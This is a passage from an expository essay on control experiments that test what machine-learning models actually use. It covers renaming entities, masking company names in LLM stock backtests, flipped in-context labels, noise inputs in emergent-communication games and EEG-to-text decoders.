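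Eid and colleagues audited such predictors in 2021 and found that they relied heavily on how often each protein appeared among the binding and the non-binding pairs. Models that predict which small molecules bind to a protein have the same problem. Tasnina and colleagues recount that Chatterjee and colleagues randomised the input features of several leading models, and the models did as well as before because they relied on the number of recorded partners.

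Bernett and colleagues reported in 2024 that holding out proteins by name isn't enough. Many proteins have close relatives with almost the same amino acid sequence, so a network can treat a new protein like a familiar one. When the data were split at random, the networks they tested learned only from these similarities and from how many partners each protein had. Performance fell to chance when the researchers kept similar sequences out of the test set. Replacing descriptions with codes would have revealed only part of this problem. Codes erase the resemblance between relatives, so a network given descriptions could outperform one given codes on new proteins just by recognizing near-duplicates. The same could happen with drugs, many of which are slight variations on older ones.

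### Unnecessary or unused

Retraining on codes doesn't establish Çandır and colleagues' claim that the synergy models bypass the true features and rely only on patterns in the scores. The network that received descriptions may still have used them. For example, it might have learned that two drugs that block the same enzyme rarely help each other. A network with codes could instead memorize which pairs are unhelpful, and the two networks would score alike on drugs seen in training.

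Çandır and colleagues also trained a second model to predict, from the descriptions, the errors that each network made with codes. (They left out DeepDDS, which only classifies.) If descriptions had led to correct answers where codes failed, the second model should have corrected some of those errors. In most cases its predictions had almost no correlation with the actual errors, and adding them to the first network's output didn't improve the score. JointSyn was a partial exception, because its second model predicted some of the errors, but the combined score was still no better. These results make it unlikely that descriptions and codes succeed on very different examples, but they don't rule out that the original networks reached the same answers through chemistry.

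The tests on new drugs give better evidence of what a network has learned from descriptions, because the tests with identity codes show only what another network can do without them. If a network has learned a general rule about an enzyme, the rule should carry over to a new drug that blocks the same enzyme. MatchMaker's correlation of 0.13 on pairs of new drugs suggests that it had learned few rules of this kind. But it trained on less data for that test, since holding out whole drugs meant discarding about 68% of the data set, and it may also have learned rules that hold only for drugs like those in the training set. The experiments with artificial drugs examine which features the trained models weigh most heavily. They show that a model can score perfectly while relying on many of the wrong features, but not that MatchMaker or DeepSynergy did so.

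Giving the original network another drug's descriptors at test time, with its weights fixed, wouldn't show whether it uses the descriptors as chemical information or as names for the drugs. The swap changes both, so the score would fall either way. The experimenter has to separate the two, for instance by testing a drug that is new to the network but works like a familiar one.

Even when descriptions outperform arbitrary codes, the cause can be trivial. Sato and colleagues tested models on a boron compound that was absent from the training data, although two variants of it were present. One-hot codes had an R² of −0.43, worse than always predicting the average, while T5Chem, a language model that reads chemical formulas as text, reached 0.63. But T5Chem's predictions matched the measured yields of one of the two variants even more closely, with an R² of 0.96. In the written formulas, the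 boron atom has no charge in that variant or the new compound, but has a negative charge in the other variant. T5Chem seems to have reproduced the yields of the variant whose formula looked more like the new compound's.

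## Renaming people, companies and categories at test time

Few researchers could afford to retrain a large language model on identity codes, as the drug studies did with much smaller networks. But a language model can often interpret an arbitrary name without retraining, because the surrounding text describes what its bearer did. An experimenter can therefore rename every person, company or place in a passage one to one and ask the same model the same question. The relations within the text stay the same, but the new names have no link to anything the model memorised about the old ones.

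### One passage with two sets of names

Here is an invented passage:

> Delegations from Denmark and Peru met in Lima on Monday. Denmark offered to buy copper. The hosts will draft the contract.

After renaming, it reads:

> Delegations from Entity 4 and Entity 9 met in Entity 2 on Monday. Entity 4 offered to buy copper. The hosts will draft the contract.

Both versions include the name of the country that offered to buy copper. With the real names, a model could also guess the answer, because Peru is one of the world's largest copper producers and Denmark isn't.

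If the model answers correctly with both sets of names, the passage was enough, though the model may still have used what it learned about copper in training when the real names were there. If it's right only with the real names, it probably relied on what it had learned about the two countries, unless the odd names themselves caused the errors. If it's right only with the new names, the real ones were leading it to the wrong answer, which could happen if the passage had Peru buying copper from Denmark. If it's wrong both times, it has trouble with the passage itself, and we learn little about the effect of names from the comparison.

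The experimenter can also swap "Denmark" and "Peru" throughout, so that the text and general knowledge point to different answers. A model that follows the text now answers "Peru", while one that relies on general knowledge of the copper trade still answers "Denmark". Both names are ordinary, so odd wording can't explain the result.

Renaming can fail in two ways. First, it can remove knowledge that a reader legitimately needs. If answering who will draft the contract requires knowing that Lima is in Peru, nobody could answer after the renaming, so a wrong answer wouldn't show that the model had been taking a shortcut before. Second, the model may re-identify what was renamed. If the passage also mentioned that the hosts had shown their guests Machu Picchu, and the experimenter forgot to rename it, the model could work out that the host was Peru and use everything it knew about the country.

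### Numbered entities in news articles

The method goes back to a 2015 reading test for neural networks. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues made over a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the websites summarise in bullet points. For each question, they deleted one name from a bullet point, and the network had to fill the gap by reading the article.

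Some gaps are easy to fill without the article. A program that has only counted which words follow one another in the Daily Mail can guess that a headline about beating breast something-or-other is about cancer. To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues processed each article in three steps:

1. Software grouped all the expressions that referred to the same person, place or organisation.
2. It replaced each group with a numbered marker, such as @entity4.
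3. Every time a network received the article, the numbers were reassigned at random.

Because of the third step, a marker keeps its meaning only within one article, so a network can't learn a politician's record from the training data the way it could learn a drug's record from the drug codes. The networks were both trained and tested on markers, so the markers served to block a shortcut rather than to test what an existing network relied on.

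In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand. They judged 17 too ambiguous or difficult for people to answer with confidence, and noted that the markers sometimes make a question impossible for a human reader. Another eight contained serious errors in the grouping of names. In one, the question concerned a cancelled show for @entity280, but the article called the same group @entity249. Because the renaming was not one to one, it removed a link between the question and the article that the reader needed.

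The markers also left other shortcuts in place. Renaming prevents a network from using what it has learned about a name, but the network can still use how often the entity appears in the article. Chen and colleagues built a simple classifier from features such as this frequency and whether the words next to an entity match those next to the gap. It answered 67.9% of the CNN test questions correctly, compared with 63.8% for the best network that Hermann and colleagues had tested. Only two of the 100 questions that Chen and colleagues read required combining several sentences.

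The numbering of entities can also carry information. When Chen and colleagues numbered entities in order of appearance, their own network's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.6%, possibly because the numbers now indicated how early each entity appeared, one of the features that helped the simple classifier.

### Company names and stock returns

Financial researchers now use renaming on language models they cannot retrain. In a backtest, they ask a model whether old news is good or bad for a company's shares, then calculate what an investor would have earned by following its answers. If the model's training data include text written after the news, it may have memorized what happened to the shares.

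Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, separate two effects of a company's name. The headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neutral. A model might label it bad because it has memorized that those earnings were poor, which is look-ahead bias. It might instead label it good because it has learned only that Google did well in 2019. They call this second effect distraction, which covers every effect of the name except memory of the events right after the news.

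They gave headlines to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and then repeated the test with "Blahblahblah" in place of the company and its best-known products. An imaginary investor bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for a day. The table gives the average daily return in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

| Headlines | Period | Real names | Renamed | p-value of the difference |
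|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | before training cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | before training cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | after training cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | after training cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Remembering the outcome should raise returns, so one would expect renaming to lower them in the first two rows. It raised them. Write D for the return with real names minus the return without, L for the contribution of look-ahead bias, and G for that of distraction:

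D = L + G

Before the cutoff, D was −5.89 for the web headlines and −3.10 for Thomson Reuters. L cannot be negative if remembering the outcome only helps, so G must have been negative and larger in magnitude than L. Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge of the companies hurt more than memory of the outcomes helped.

The same table can't be used to work out how large L was. L is zero after the cutoff, so D then measures G alone, and subtracting it from the earlier D would leave L if G were the same in both periods. For Thomson Reuters this gives −3.10 + 6.16, or about 3 basis points of look-ahead bias. For the web headlines it gives −5.89 − 5.23, or about −11, but L can't be negative. Part of the problem is noise, since the later period covers only 314 trading days. G probably also differs between the periods, because a company's later fortunes can distract a model only if they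 are in its training data. For example, GPT-3.5 rated the news that Pfizer had agreed to buy Allergan as bad for Allergan's shares, but as good when Allergan was renamed Blahblahblah. The shares rose 6% at first and fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The first rating may have reflected the collapse, which was misleading for a one-day bet.

The finding that names do harm also depends on the scoring method. On the web headlines from before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 picked the wrong direction for 17.6% of headlines with real names and 38.95% after renaming, so the names helped by this measure. On the Thomson Reuters headlines, the error rate fell from about 16% to 13% after renaming. This agrees with the returns, so the evidence for harmful distraction is more consistent for that dataset.

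### Recognising a company without its name

Glasserman and Lin hid only the name of the company whose shares were in question, so one headline became "AMD's Stock Sinks, Blahblahblah Soars After WSJ Report Of Advanced Merger Talks". A model that knows AMD bought Xilinx can easily fill in the name. *CAME* (2026), a study of revenue forecasting, replaces company names with "Entity X" and warns that the currency, fiscal dates and size of the revenue may still identify the firm.

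A later study, *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), measured how often a model can still identify a company after masking. It masked transcripts of companies' earnings calls with investors, then asked GPT-4o-mini to name the company. The model succeeded for 82% of transcripts when a small name-finding program did the masking, 57% when a larger program did it, and 19% when GPT-4o-mini did it.

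Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic go further with a method they call entity neutering. One language model repeatedly masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until an independent model no longer recognises the company. According to an abstract published by the Universidad de Chile, this reduced identification to chance level in more than 500,000 financial news articles.

Ordinary masking works less well on the models of late 2026. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed names, stock symbols, people, dates and price moves from news about large American companies. They then gave each model four candidates of similar size from the same industry. Commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model could beat 25% by favouring companies that are often in the news, so the researchers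 chose wrong candidates with similar amounts of coverage. They calculated that a guess based on coverage alone would then be right 28% of the time, compared with 36% if the wrong candidates were drawn at random. These rates aren't comparable with those for the transcripts, because choosing among four companies is much easier than naming one without a list.

A model can recognise a company without remembering what its shares did. Dehkordi and colleagues found that restoring the names didn't strengthen the link between one commercial model's forecasts and the returns. Like the commercial models, an open model that picked the right company in only 32% of cases made forecasts that matched how shares moved overnight but not after the market opened. Wu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o-mini's readings of masked transcripts were no more informative when it could name the company. Dehkordi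 and colleagues can't rule out memory, because every model they used came out after the period they tested. They have planned a further test on news from after the models' release, which would check this more directly.

Models find it much harder to identify a company from numbers alone. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let language models trade Chinese shares using only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. They replaced stock codes and dates with aliases that stayed the same throughout a run and changed between runs, much like the entity markers in the CNN articles. The models could get data through software tools, so the aliases had to cover the tools' output too. The best of ten models included the right stock among five guesses 10.2% of the time. None got both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

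Zhu and colleagues found that one model called a stock a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more when it could see the real stock code. When it saw the same numbers under aliases, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. Yet returns hardly changed in the main experiments. A model with the research tools had a median return of −2.11% with real codes and dates and −1.83% with aliases. If Zhu and colleagues had compared only returns, they would have missed the model's reliance on names.

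### Evidence that disappears with the name

A company's name can also help a model understand the news. Wu and colleagues give the example of an annual income of $10 million, which would be dreadful for Apple but excellent for a firm that had never made a profit. A reader who doesn't know the company can't tell whether the news is good or bad.

To measure this loss separately from look-ahead bias, the researchers used 7,382 transcripts from after the models' training cutoff, when no model could remember the outcome. GPT-4o-mini scored the tone of each call, and the researchers calculated how closely the scores tracked the share's return that day. The coefficient was 2.487 with the original text and between 2.331 and 2.435 after masking. For the larger GPT-4o, it fell from 2.528 to 2.005, about a fifth. Masking had removed only legitimate evidence, so such a fall does not prove look-ahead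 bias.

The masking that hid companies best also lowered the coefficient least. After GPT-4o-mini masked the transcripts, it could name only 19% of the companies, and the coefficient was 2.435. The larger name-finding program left 57% identifiable and lowered the coefficient to 2.331. It replaced more of the text, including dates and amounts of money, and Wu and colleagues trace most of the loss to missing numbers and names of companies and people. The differences are small, but they suggest that experimenters can avoid some of the loss by masking only the numbers that identify the company.

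This loss complicates a claim about entity neutering. In articles whose company the other model no longer recognised, the tone scores before and after neutering agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. The abstract treats the remaining difference as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. In the notation above, this difference is D, which is at least as large as L only if G is zero or positive. If the names also distract the model, as Glasserman and Lin found, the look-ahead bias could be larger than D.

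Wu and colleagues doubt that look-ahead bias matters much for judging tone, because masking reduced performance about as much before the training cutoff as after it. But there is evidence of the bias in forecasts based on stock news. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) scores each forecast for how prone it is to look-ahead bias. According to ABFER's *Discussion*, a set of slides on that research, a one-standard-deviation rise in this score strengthened the link between the model's reading of stock news and returns by about 32%. After the training cutoff, the score made no significant difference, as one would expect if it measured memory. Both results can be right, because Wu and colleagues studied how well a model reads the tone of a call on the day of the call.

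Renaming a company can't separate a remembered outcome from a lasting opinion of the company, because hiding the name removes both. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls the opinion a "brand prior" and gives the belief that NVIDIA is a strong company as an example. An investor could have held that belief at the time, so removing it also removes legitimate reasoning.

The alternative to renaming is to keep the names and use models trained only on text from before a given date, as *DatedGPT* (2026) does. When these models' rating of the news was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was 28.3 basis points higher, compared with 29.5 for an ordinary model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The similarity suggests that knowledge of the future added little, although the models also differ in size and training. Because this control requires training new models, it can't show what any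 particular commercial model relies on.

### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Experimenters can rename categories too. A prompt often includes a few solved examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. The model can learn the rule from the examples, or it can go by what the two words mean. Three alterations separate these possibilities:

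| Labels in the examples | Rule that the examples teach | Meaning of the labels | Label for a new favourable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | helps | "positive", from the meaning |
| Flipped | the usual rule reversed | misleads | "negative", if the model follows the examples |
| Meaningless but consistent, such as "foo" for favourable reviews | the usual rule | gives no help | "foo", from the examples |

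In 2022, Min and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that using random labels in the prompt's examples lowered scores only slightly in a dozen language models, including GPT-3. The examples still showed which labels were available, what the texts looked like and how to format an answer, and the models could infer the rest from the words' meanings. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so this result doesn't show that the models were unable to learn one from examples.

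Wei and colleagues tested that ability in 2023, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. When labels were flipped, small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but the largest models of the time could follow the examples instead. The larger models were also better at learning meaningless labels. Those models are now several generations old, and size no longer seems to separate models so clearly on this ability. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters could learn flipped labels in tasks that depend on the text in the prompt.

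When there are only two possible labels, a score near 50% with flipped labels is hard to interpret. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the flipped label for 51.6% of reviews in one collection and 52.6% in another. They may have followed the examples half the time and the labels' usual meanings the other half, or they may have guessed at random, which would also give about 50%. Testing with meaningless labels helps because a model that scores well above chance with them must be learning from the examples.

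A small experiment from LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, used both kinds of label. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (May 2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the numbers inside a language model while it processed a sentence. They either set a random selection of the numbers to zero, which is called dropout, or added random noise. In the prompt, they gave the model a labelled example of each disturbance and asked which one a new sentence had received.

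Qwen3-32B did better with the correct labels than with "dropout" and "noise" swapped, at almost every strength of disturbance. It could still learn the swapped labels, but less accurately, even with more examples. When the labels were X and Y, swapping them made little difference, so the model was probably helped by the meanings of "dropout" and "noise" rather than affected by label swapping in general.

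Words that only seem neutral are less reliable labels. Exchanging "rotation" and "permutation", which name neither disturbance, did change the accuracy, and the direction of the change depended on which disturbance was stronger. An experimenter who tried only that pair might have concluded that any two words would have this effect. In a version of the test without solved examples, Fornasiere and colleagues tried 50 alternative pairs of labels on Qwen3-32B. Synonyms such as "masking" and "jitter" gave results like those for the correct words, but X and Y did not.

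## Feeding a network noise in training, at test or both

Renaming works when the input consists of names or labels. With a photograph or a brain recording, experimenters often replace the whole input, commonly with noise. They can use noise in training, at test or both. This makes four combinations, including the ordinary experiment without noise.

### What each combination measures

| Training inputs | Test inputs | What the score measures |
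|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | the network's ordinary performance |
| Real | Noise | how well the same network does when the input carries no information about the answer |
| Noise | Noise | how well a network can do without the input, from answer frequencies or the rest of the prompt |
| Noise | Real | how a network that has learned nothing from real inputs handles them |

The second row is a test-time control. If its score matches the ordinary one, the ordinary score didn't depend on the input's content. If it's lower, either the network relied on that content or the noise disrupted the network. The third row is a retrained control, and its score estimates the prior-only baseline.

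Training a network on noise helps to interpret the drop in accuracy when another network, trained on real inputs, is tested on noise. Suppose a network answers 70% of questions about pictures correctly, but 40% when noise replaces the pictures. A second network, trained and tested on noise, scores 68%. The pictures therefore add only about 2 points to what a network of this design can achieve, although the first network lost 30 points without them. The first network may have used the pictures for answers it could have learned to give from the questions alone, or the noise may have disrupted its processing.

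The experimenter can then test the noise-trained network on real pictures. If its accuracy also drops to about 40%, unfamiliar input can cause a fall that large on its own, because this network never learned to rely on information from pictures. If its accuracy stays at 68%, unfamiliarity becomes a less likely explanation for the first network's fall. This check is rough, since switching from pictures to noise may be more disruptive than switching from noise to pictures.

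All four scores have to come from held-out examples, because networks can memorise noise and random labels, even in datasets much larger than CIFAR10. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network learned random labels for 95.20% of the training photographs. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR10, a little over 100,000 weights would be enough, and the version of Inception they trained had more than 1.6 million. Drawing new noise every time an example comes up in training can make memorisation harder.

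### Two networks that communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested pairs of networks that had learned to communicate about photographs. The networks play a game that Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced a year earlier:

1. Two networks, the Sender and the Receiver, get the same two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. Only the Sender gets the information that one of them is the target.
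2. The Sender picks one of 100 symbols, which have no meaning at the start of training.
3. The Receiver gets the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and picks a photograph.
4. If it picks the target, both networks earn a reward of 1. Training adjusts their weights so that they earn rewards more often.

People would probably solve this by using the symbols as words, for example one for beavers and one for bayonets. To make the networks more likely to do the same, a second version of the game gives the Receiver different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so the Sender gets one beaver and the Receiver another.

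Before a photograph reaches the Sender or Receiver, VGG, a network already trained to recognise objects, turns it into 4,096 numbers called features. For the noise test, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these features with random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled in the same way as the real ones. They didn't put noisy pictures through VGG, although later papers call the test "Gaussian blobs".

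The table gives the average reward as a percentage of the maximum. Random guessing would earn 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The networks had trained only on photographs, yet they scored 95% and 87% on noise. They must have used their input, since ignoring it would have given a score of 50%. Two random vectors contain no information about beavers or bayonets, but they still differ from each other, much as identity codes do, so the Sender and Receiver could tell them apart.

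The networks could succeed on noise even if they had extracted concept-level information in training, though Bouchacourt and Baroni take the result to suggest that the networks hadn't. For example, the networks might have learned to compare how furry the two objects are. They could measure furriness as a weighted sum of the 4,096 features, and the Sender could send one symbol if the target has the larger sum and another if it has the smaller. Two random vectors also have different sums, so this rule would work just as well on noise. Success on noise shows that the networks can communicate without objects, but they may still use information about objects when they get photographs.

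The rewards on photographs suggest that the symbols did carry some of this information. When the Sender and Receiver have photographs of different beavers, they can do better than 50% only by using something that photographs of beavers have in common. Even the networks that had trained on identical photographs earned 72% in this version. They may have used something crude, such as the colour of water, but it must have had some connection to the kind of object.

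### Comparing the networks' representations

Bouchacourt and Baroni compared how the networks represented real photographs using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. The Sender and Receiver each convert a photograph's features into their own vector. For each network, the researchers calculated how similar these vectors were for every pair among 4,610 photographs, and they did the same for the VGG features. They then correlated the lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that two networks rank the pairs from most to least alike in the same order.

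After the networks trained on identical photographs, the correlation was 0.98 between the Sender and the Receiver but only 0.33 between either of them and the VGG features. These are averages over the 96 of 100 training runs in which the networks learned to communicate. In the four that failed, the networks stayed closer to the features, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.42. In the game with different photographs, only 19 runs succeeded. In those runs, the correlation was 0.90 between the two networks, 0.40 between the Sender and the features, and 0.37 between the Receiver and the features.

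Bouchacourt and Baroni found that photographs of the same kind of object were less similar inside the Sender than in the features. The average similarity of such photographs was 1.94 standard deviations above the average for all pairs in the features, and 0.57 above it in the Sender. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 to −0.27, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against a harmless explanation for the low correlation with the features. The game never requires the networks to tell one dog from another, so they might have learned to treat all dogs alike, but that should have made photographs of dogs more similar inside the Sender.

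This is better evidence of how the networks handled objects than the noise test is, because it comes from real photographs. It also shows that some resemblance between objects of the same kind remained, since 0.57 is above average. Networks trained on different photographs kept more of it, at 1.07.

### Swapping the target

Bouchacourt and Baroni also gave the Sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors, making each vector the target in turn. For more than 99% of the pairs, the Sender's preferred symbol changed with the target. They take this as a sign that the Sender compares the two inputs rather than using symbols to name stable properties of the target. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) had described such a comparison rule for networks with only two symbols, which might use one symbol if a particular feature is larger in the target than in the other picture.

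But a Sender that names properties of the target would also have to change its symbol when the other vector becomes the target, because otherwise the Receiver could only guess. With 100 equally common names to choose from, a Sender that ignored the other vector would still change its symbol for 99% of random pairs. A more informative test would keep the target and replace the other vector. A name for the target would stay the same, whereas the result of a comparison would often change.

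Vocabulary size gives better evidence. Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns with anywhere from 2 to 1,000 symbols. If a Sender had two symbols and chose between them using only the target, it would give both vectors the same symbol in at least half of all random pairs. The Receiver would have to guess on those pairs, so the average reward couldn't exceed 75%. If two networks do much better than that with two symbols, the Sender must be comparing its inputs.

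### Making the shortcut harder to use

Later researchers tried to change what the networks learn. Mihai and Hare suspected that networks in such games use something like hash codes, short codes calculated from a picture's low-level content that can identify the picture without describing it. They studied a harder game by Havrylov and Titov, in which the Sender gets only the target and the Receiver has to find it among 128 pictures.

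Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, measured how much the messages conveyed about objects by averaging the ranks the Receiver gave to pictures in the target's category. Almost perfect hashing would give an average rank of about 60, and a message that fully captured the category would give 7.35. Networks that learned everything from scratch averaged 57.14, which is close to pure hashing. Adding noise to the Sender's pictures barely changed the average (57.33), but the noise left most of each picture intact, so the Sender's input was not pure noise.

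The average rank improved to 42.37 when the experimenters cropped and recoloured the target independently for the Sender and the Receiver. A fingerprint of one version no longer matched the other, and the networks' success rate fell from 94% to 72%. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (Mihai and Hare, 2019) also tried having one of the networks work out how far the Sender's picture had been rotated. In the later experiments, the average rank was 42.89 when the Sender had this task.

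Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, also altered the two networks' pictures independently, and they did repeat the noise test. Their networks learned from raw pixels, so the noise consisted of random pixels, not random features. The Receiver chose among 128 pictures, and random guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. The last column shows how closely the symbols matched the pictures' categories, on a scale from 0 to 1:

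| Pictures in training | Image-processing part | Success on photographs | Success on noise | Match with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | not significant |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

The Sender in this game sees only the target, so it can't compare two pictures. The networks that succeeded on noise must therefore have communicated some low-level property of the target's pixels. Dessì and colleagues reused the image-processing part of the trained networks to classify photographs. Accuracy was below 5% for networks trained on identical pictures and about 60% for networks trained with altered pictures.

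Success on noise doesn't rule out meaningful symbols. The networks with separate image-processing parts identified 43.4% of the noise pictures when they had trained on identical pictures, yet their symbols matched the categories at 0.50. SimCLR, an image-learning method adapted to the game for comparison, failed completely on noise but had almost the same match, 0.49.

Failure on noise doesn't prove that symbols are meaningful either, as Dessì and colleagues say. Suppose two networks communicate only the average colour of a picture. Each noise picture contains 224 by 224 random pixels with a standard deviation of 1, so its average in each colour channel would typically be within about 0.0045 of zero. All the noise pictures would therefore have nearly the same average colour, and the networks would do no better than chance on them, even though average colour is a very low-level property. To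 show that the symbols were related to objects, Dessì and colleagues had to compare them with the categories of real photographs.

The noise test has since become a common check in this field, as *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) notes. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) applied it to networks already trained on photographs, and every pair performed at chance on noise. The paper concludes that the networks weren't just communicating about low-level features. That conclusion is reasonable for codes based on pixel-level patterns that carry over to noise, but the test couldn't have detected a code based on average colour.

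### Reading sentences from brain recordings

When a network chooses from a fixed set of answers, researchers can calculate the chance score in advance. The chance score is hard to calculate for a network that writes sentences, because almost any two English sentences share a few words. Training a network on noise provides a baseline for comparison. In research on brain recordings, this method overturned the apparent success of a group of networks.

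Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers hope to turn these recordings into text, which could help people who can't speak. Many use ZuCo, two collections of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. An eye tracker records when the reader looks at each word, and researchers convert the EEG from that time into 840 numbers for that word. In a network by Wang and Ji, an encoder processes these numbers and passes the result to BART, a language model, which writes the sentence.

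Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained this network on either EEG or noise and tested it on either EEG or noise, covering all four combinations. They also tried the language models Pegasus and T5 in place of BART. They divided the data by sentence, so no sentence occurred in both the training and the test set. Otherwise, a network could have memorised a sentence from one reader's recording and reproduced it for another's.

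The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence, with a penalty if the output is too short.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART, teacher forcing | BART, without | T5, teacher forcing | T5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 | 43.50 | 16.64 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 | 43.53 | 15.42 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 | 43.47 | 15.95 |
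| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 | 43.63 | 15.54 |

With BART, the network that never received EEG did slightly better than the one trained on it. Pegasus followed the same pattern, scoring between 38.18 and 39.17 with teacher forcing and between 8.47 and 9.12 without it.

### Teacher forcing

A language model like BART writes one word at a time and bases each word on those before it. In training, developers usually give it the correct earlier words, even where its own guesses were wrong. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training faster and more stable. Wang and Ji's evaluation also used teacher forcing at test, so the network predicted each word of a sentence after receiving all the correct words before it.

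A film review in the test set reads "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." Given the words "It's not a particularly good", a language model can predict that "film" or "movie" may come next without any information from the brain. If its prediction is wrong, the correct word replaces it before the next prediction, so the error doesn't carry into later predictions. In real use, the correct words wouldn't be available, because the device is supposed to produce them.

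Teacher forcing raised the scores by a factor of roughly three or more, and a BLEU-1 near 40 looks as if the network had decoded a good part of the sentence. For this review, the networks trained on EEG and on noise produced exactly the same garbled line under teacher forcing. Without it, the EEG network produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Many outputs began with "He was", whatever the person had read.

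Under teacher forcing, comparing EEG with noise shows how much information the recording adds to the correct earlier words. In the notation of conditional usable information, X is the recording and B is those words. A recording could contain some information about a sentence and still add little, because the earlier words are already a strong hint. Without teacher forcing, the network starts from the recording alone, so even a vague idea of the topic should help. The network with BART gained nothing from EEG with or without teacher forcing.

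T5's scores weakly suggest that the recordings mattered. Without teacher forcing, its score fell by 1.2 points when noise replaced EEG at test, and by 1.1 points on a second selection of the reading data. But on that second selection, the network trained and tested on noise scored 16.26, half a point below the 16.76 of the network trained and tested on EEG. The networks trained on noise also scored about 0.4 points higher on EEG than on noise in one selection and 0.4 points lower in the other, although they had not been trained on any EEG. Without a measure of uncertainty, we can't tell whether a gap of about one point is more than chance.

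The noise may also have preserved the number of words the person read. The EEG comes as one set of numbers per word, and Jo and colleagues call for comparisons with noise of the same length. A network could use the word count to write sentences of about the right length, which would raise the baseline a little.

The 2025 review *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* lists five later papers that used similar methods and may have the same problem. It recommends noise baselines, testing with and without teacher forcing, and testing EEG-trained networks on noise.

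These results apply to particular networks trained on about ten thousand recordings, so EEG could still contain information about what a person is reading. EEG signals are weak and change from one day to the next, so a network might need many recordings of the same person and the same sentences to find a pattern. A clear gap between EEG and noise on such data would be compatible with finding no gap on ZuCo.

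### Decoders that do worse on noise

Other brain decoders have done better on this test. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) describes one that uses magnetoencephalography, a recording of the brain's magnetic fields. The trained network did significantly better with real recordings than with noise of the same mean and standard deviation. It also beat words picked at random from the story's vocabulary. That second baseline is easy to beat if every word is equally likely to be picked, because a network can learn from text alone that "the" is a better guess than "lantern". A network trained on noise would learn this too, so comparing against one is a stricter test than comparing against random words.

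For EEG, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, built a decoder called SEMKEY that first estimates a sentence's topic, tone, length and predictability from the recording. A language model then writes the sentence using these estimates and the EEG. Without teacher forcing, they tested SEMKEY and two earlier networks on EEG and on noise. The table shows content recall, the percentage of meaningful words in the correct sentence that appear in the output:

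| Network | EEG | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's | 2.04% | 2.04% |
| GLIM | 1.24% | 0.56% |
| SEMKEY | 2.71% | 0.04% |

SEMKEY's output turned to gibberish on noise, so it evidently depends on its input in some way. Wang and colleagues conclude that it strictly depends on the brain signal, but the fall in its content recall is a poor measure of how much it reads from the EEG. Wang and Ji's network wrote the same sentence for every recording and still had a content recall of 2.04%, just by using common words. By that standard, only 0.67 percentage points of SEMKEY's 2.67-point fall came from losing information in the recordings. The rest came from losing the ability to write normal sentences, which a network trained on noise would keep.

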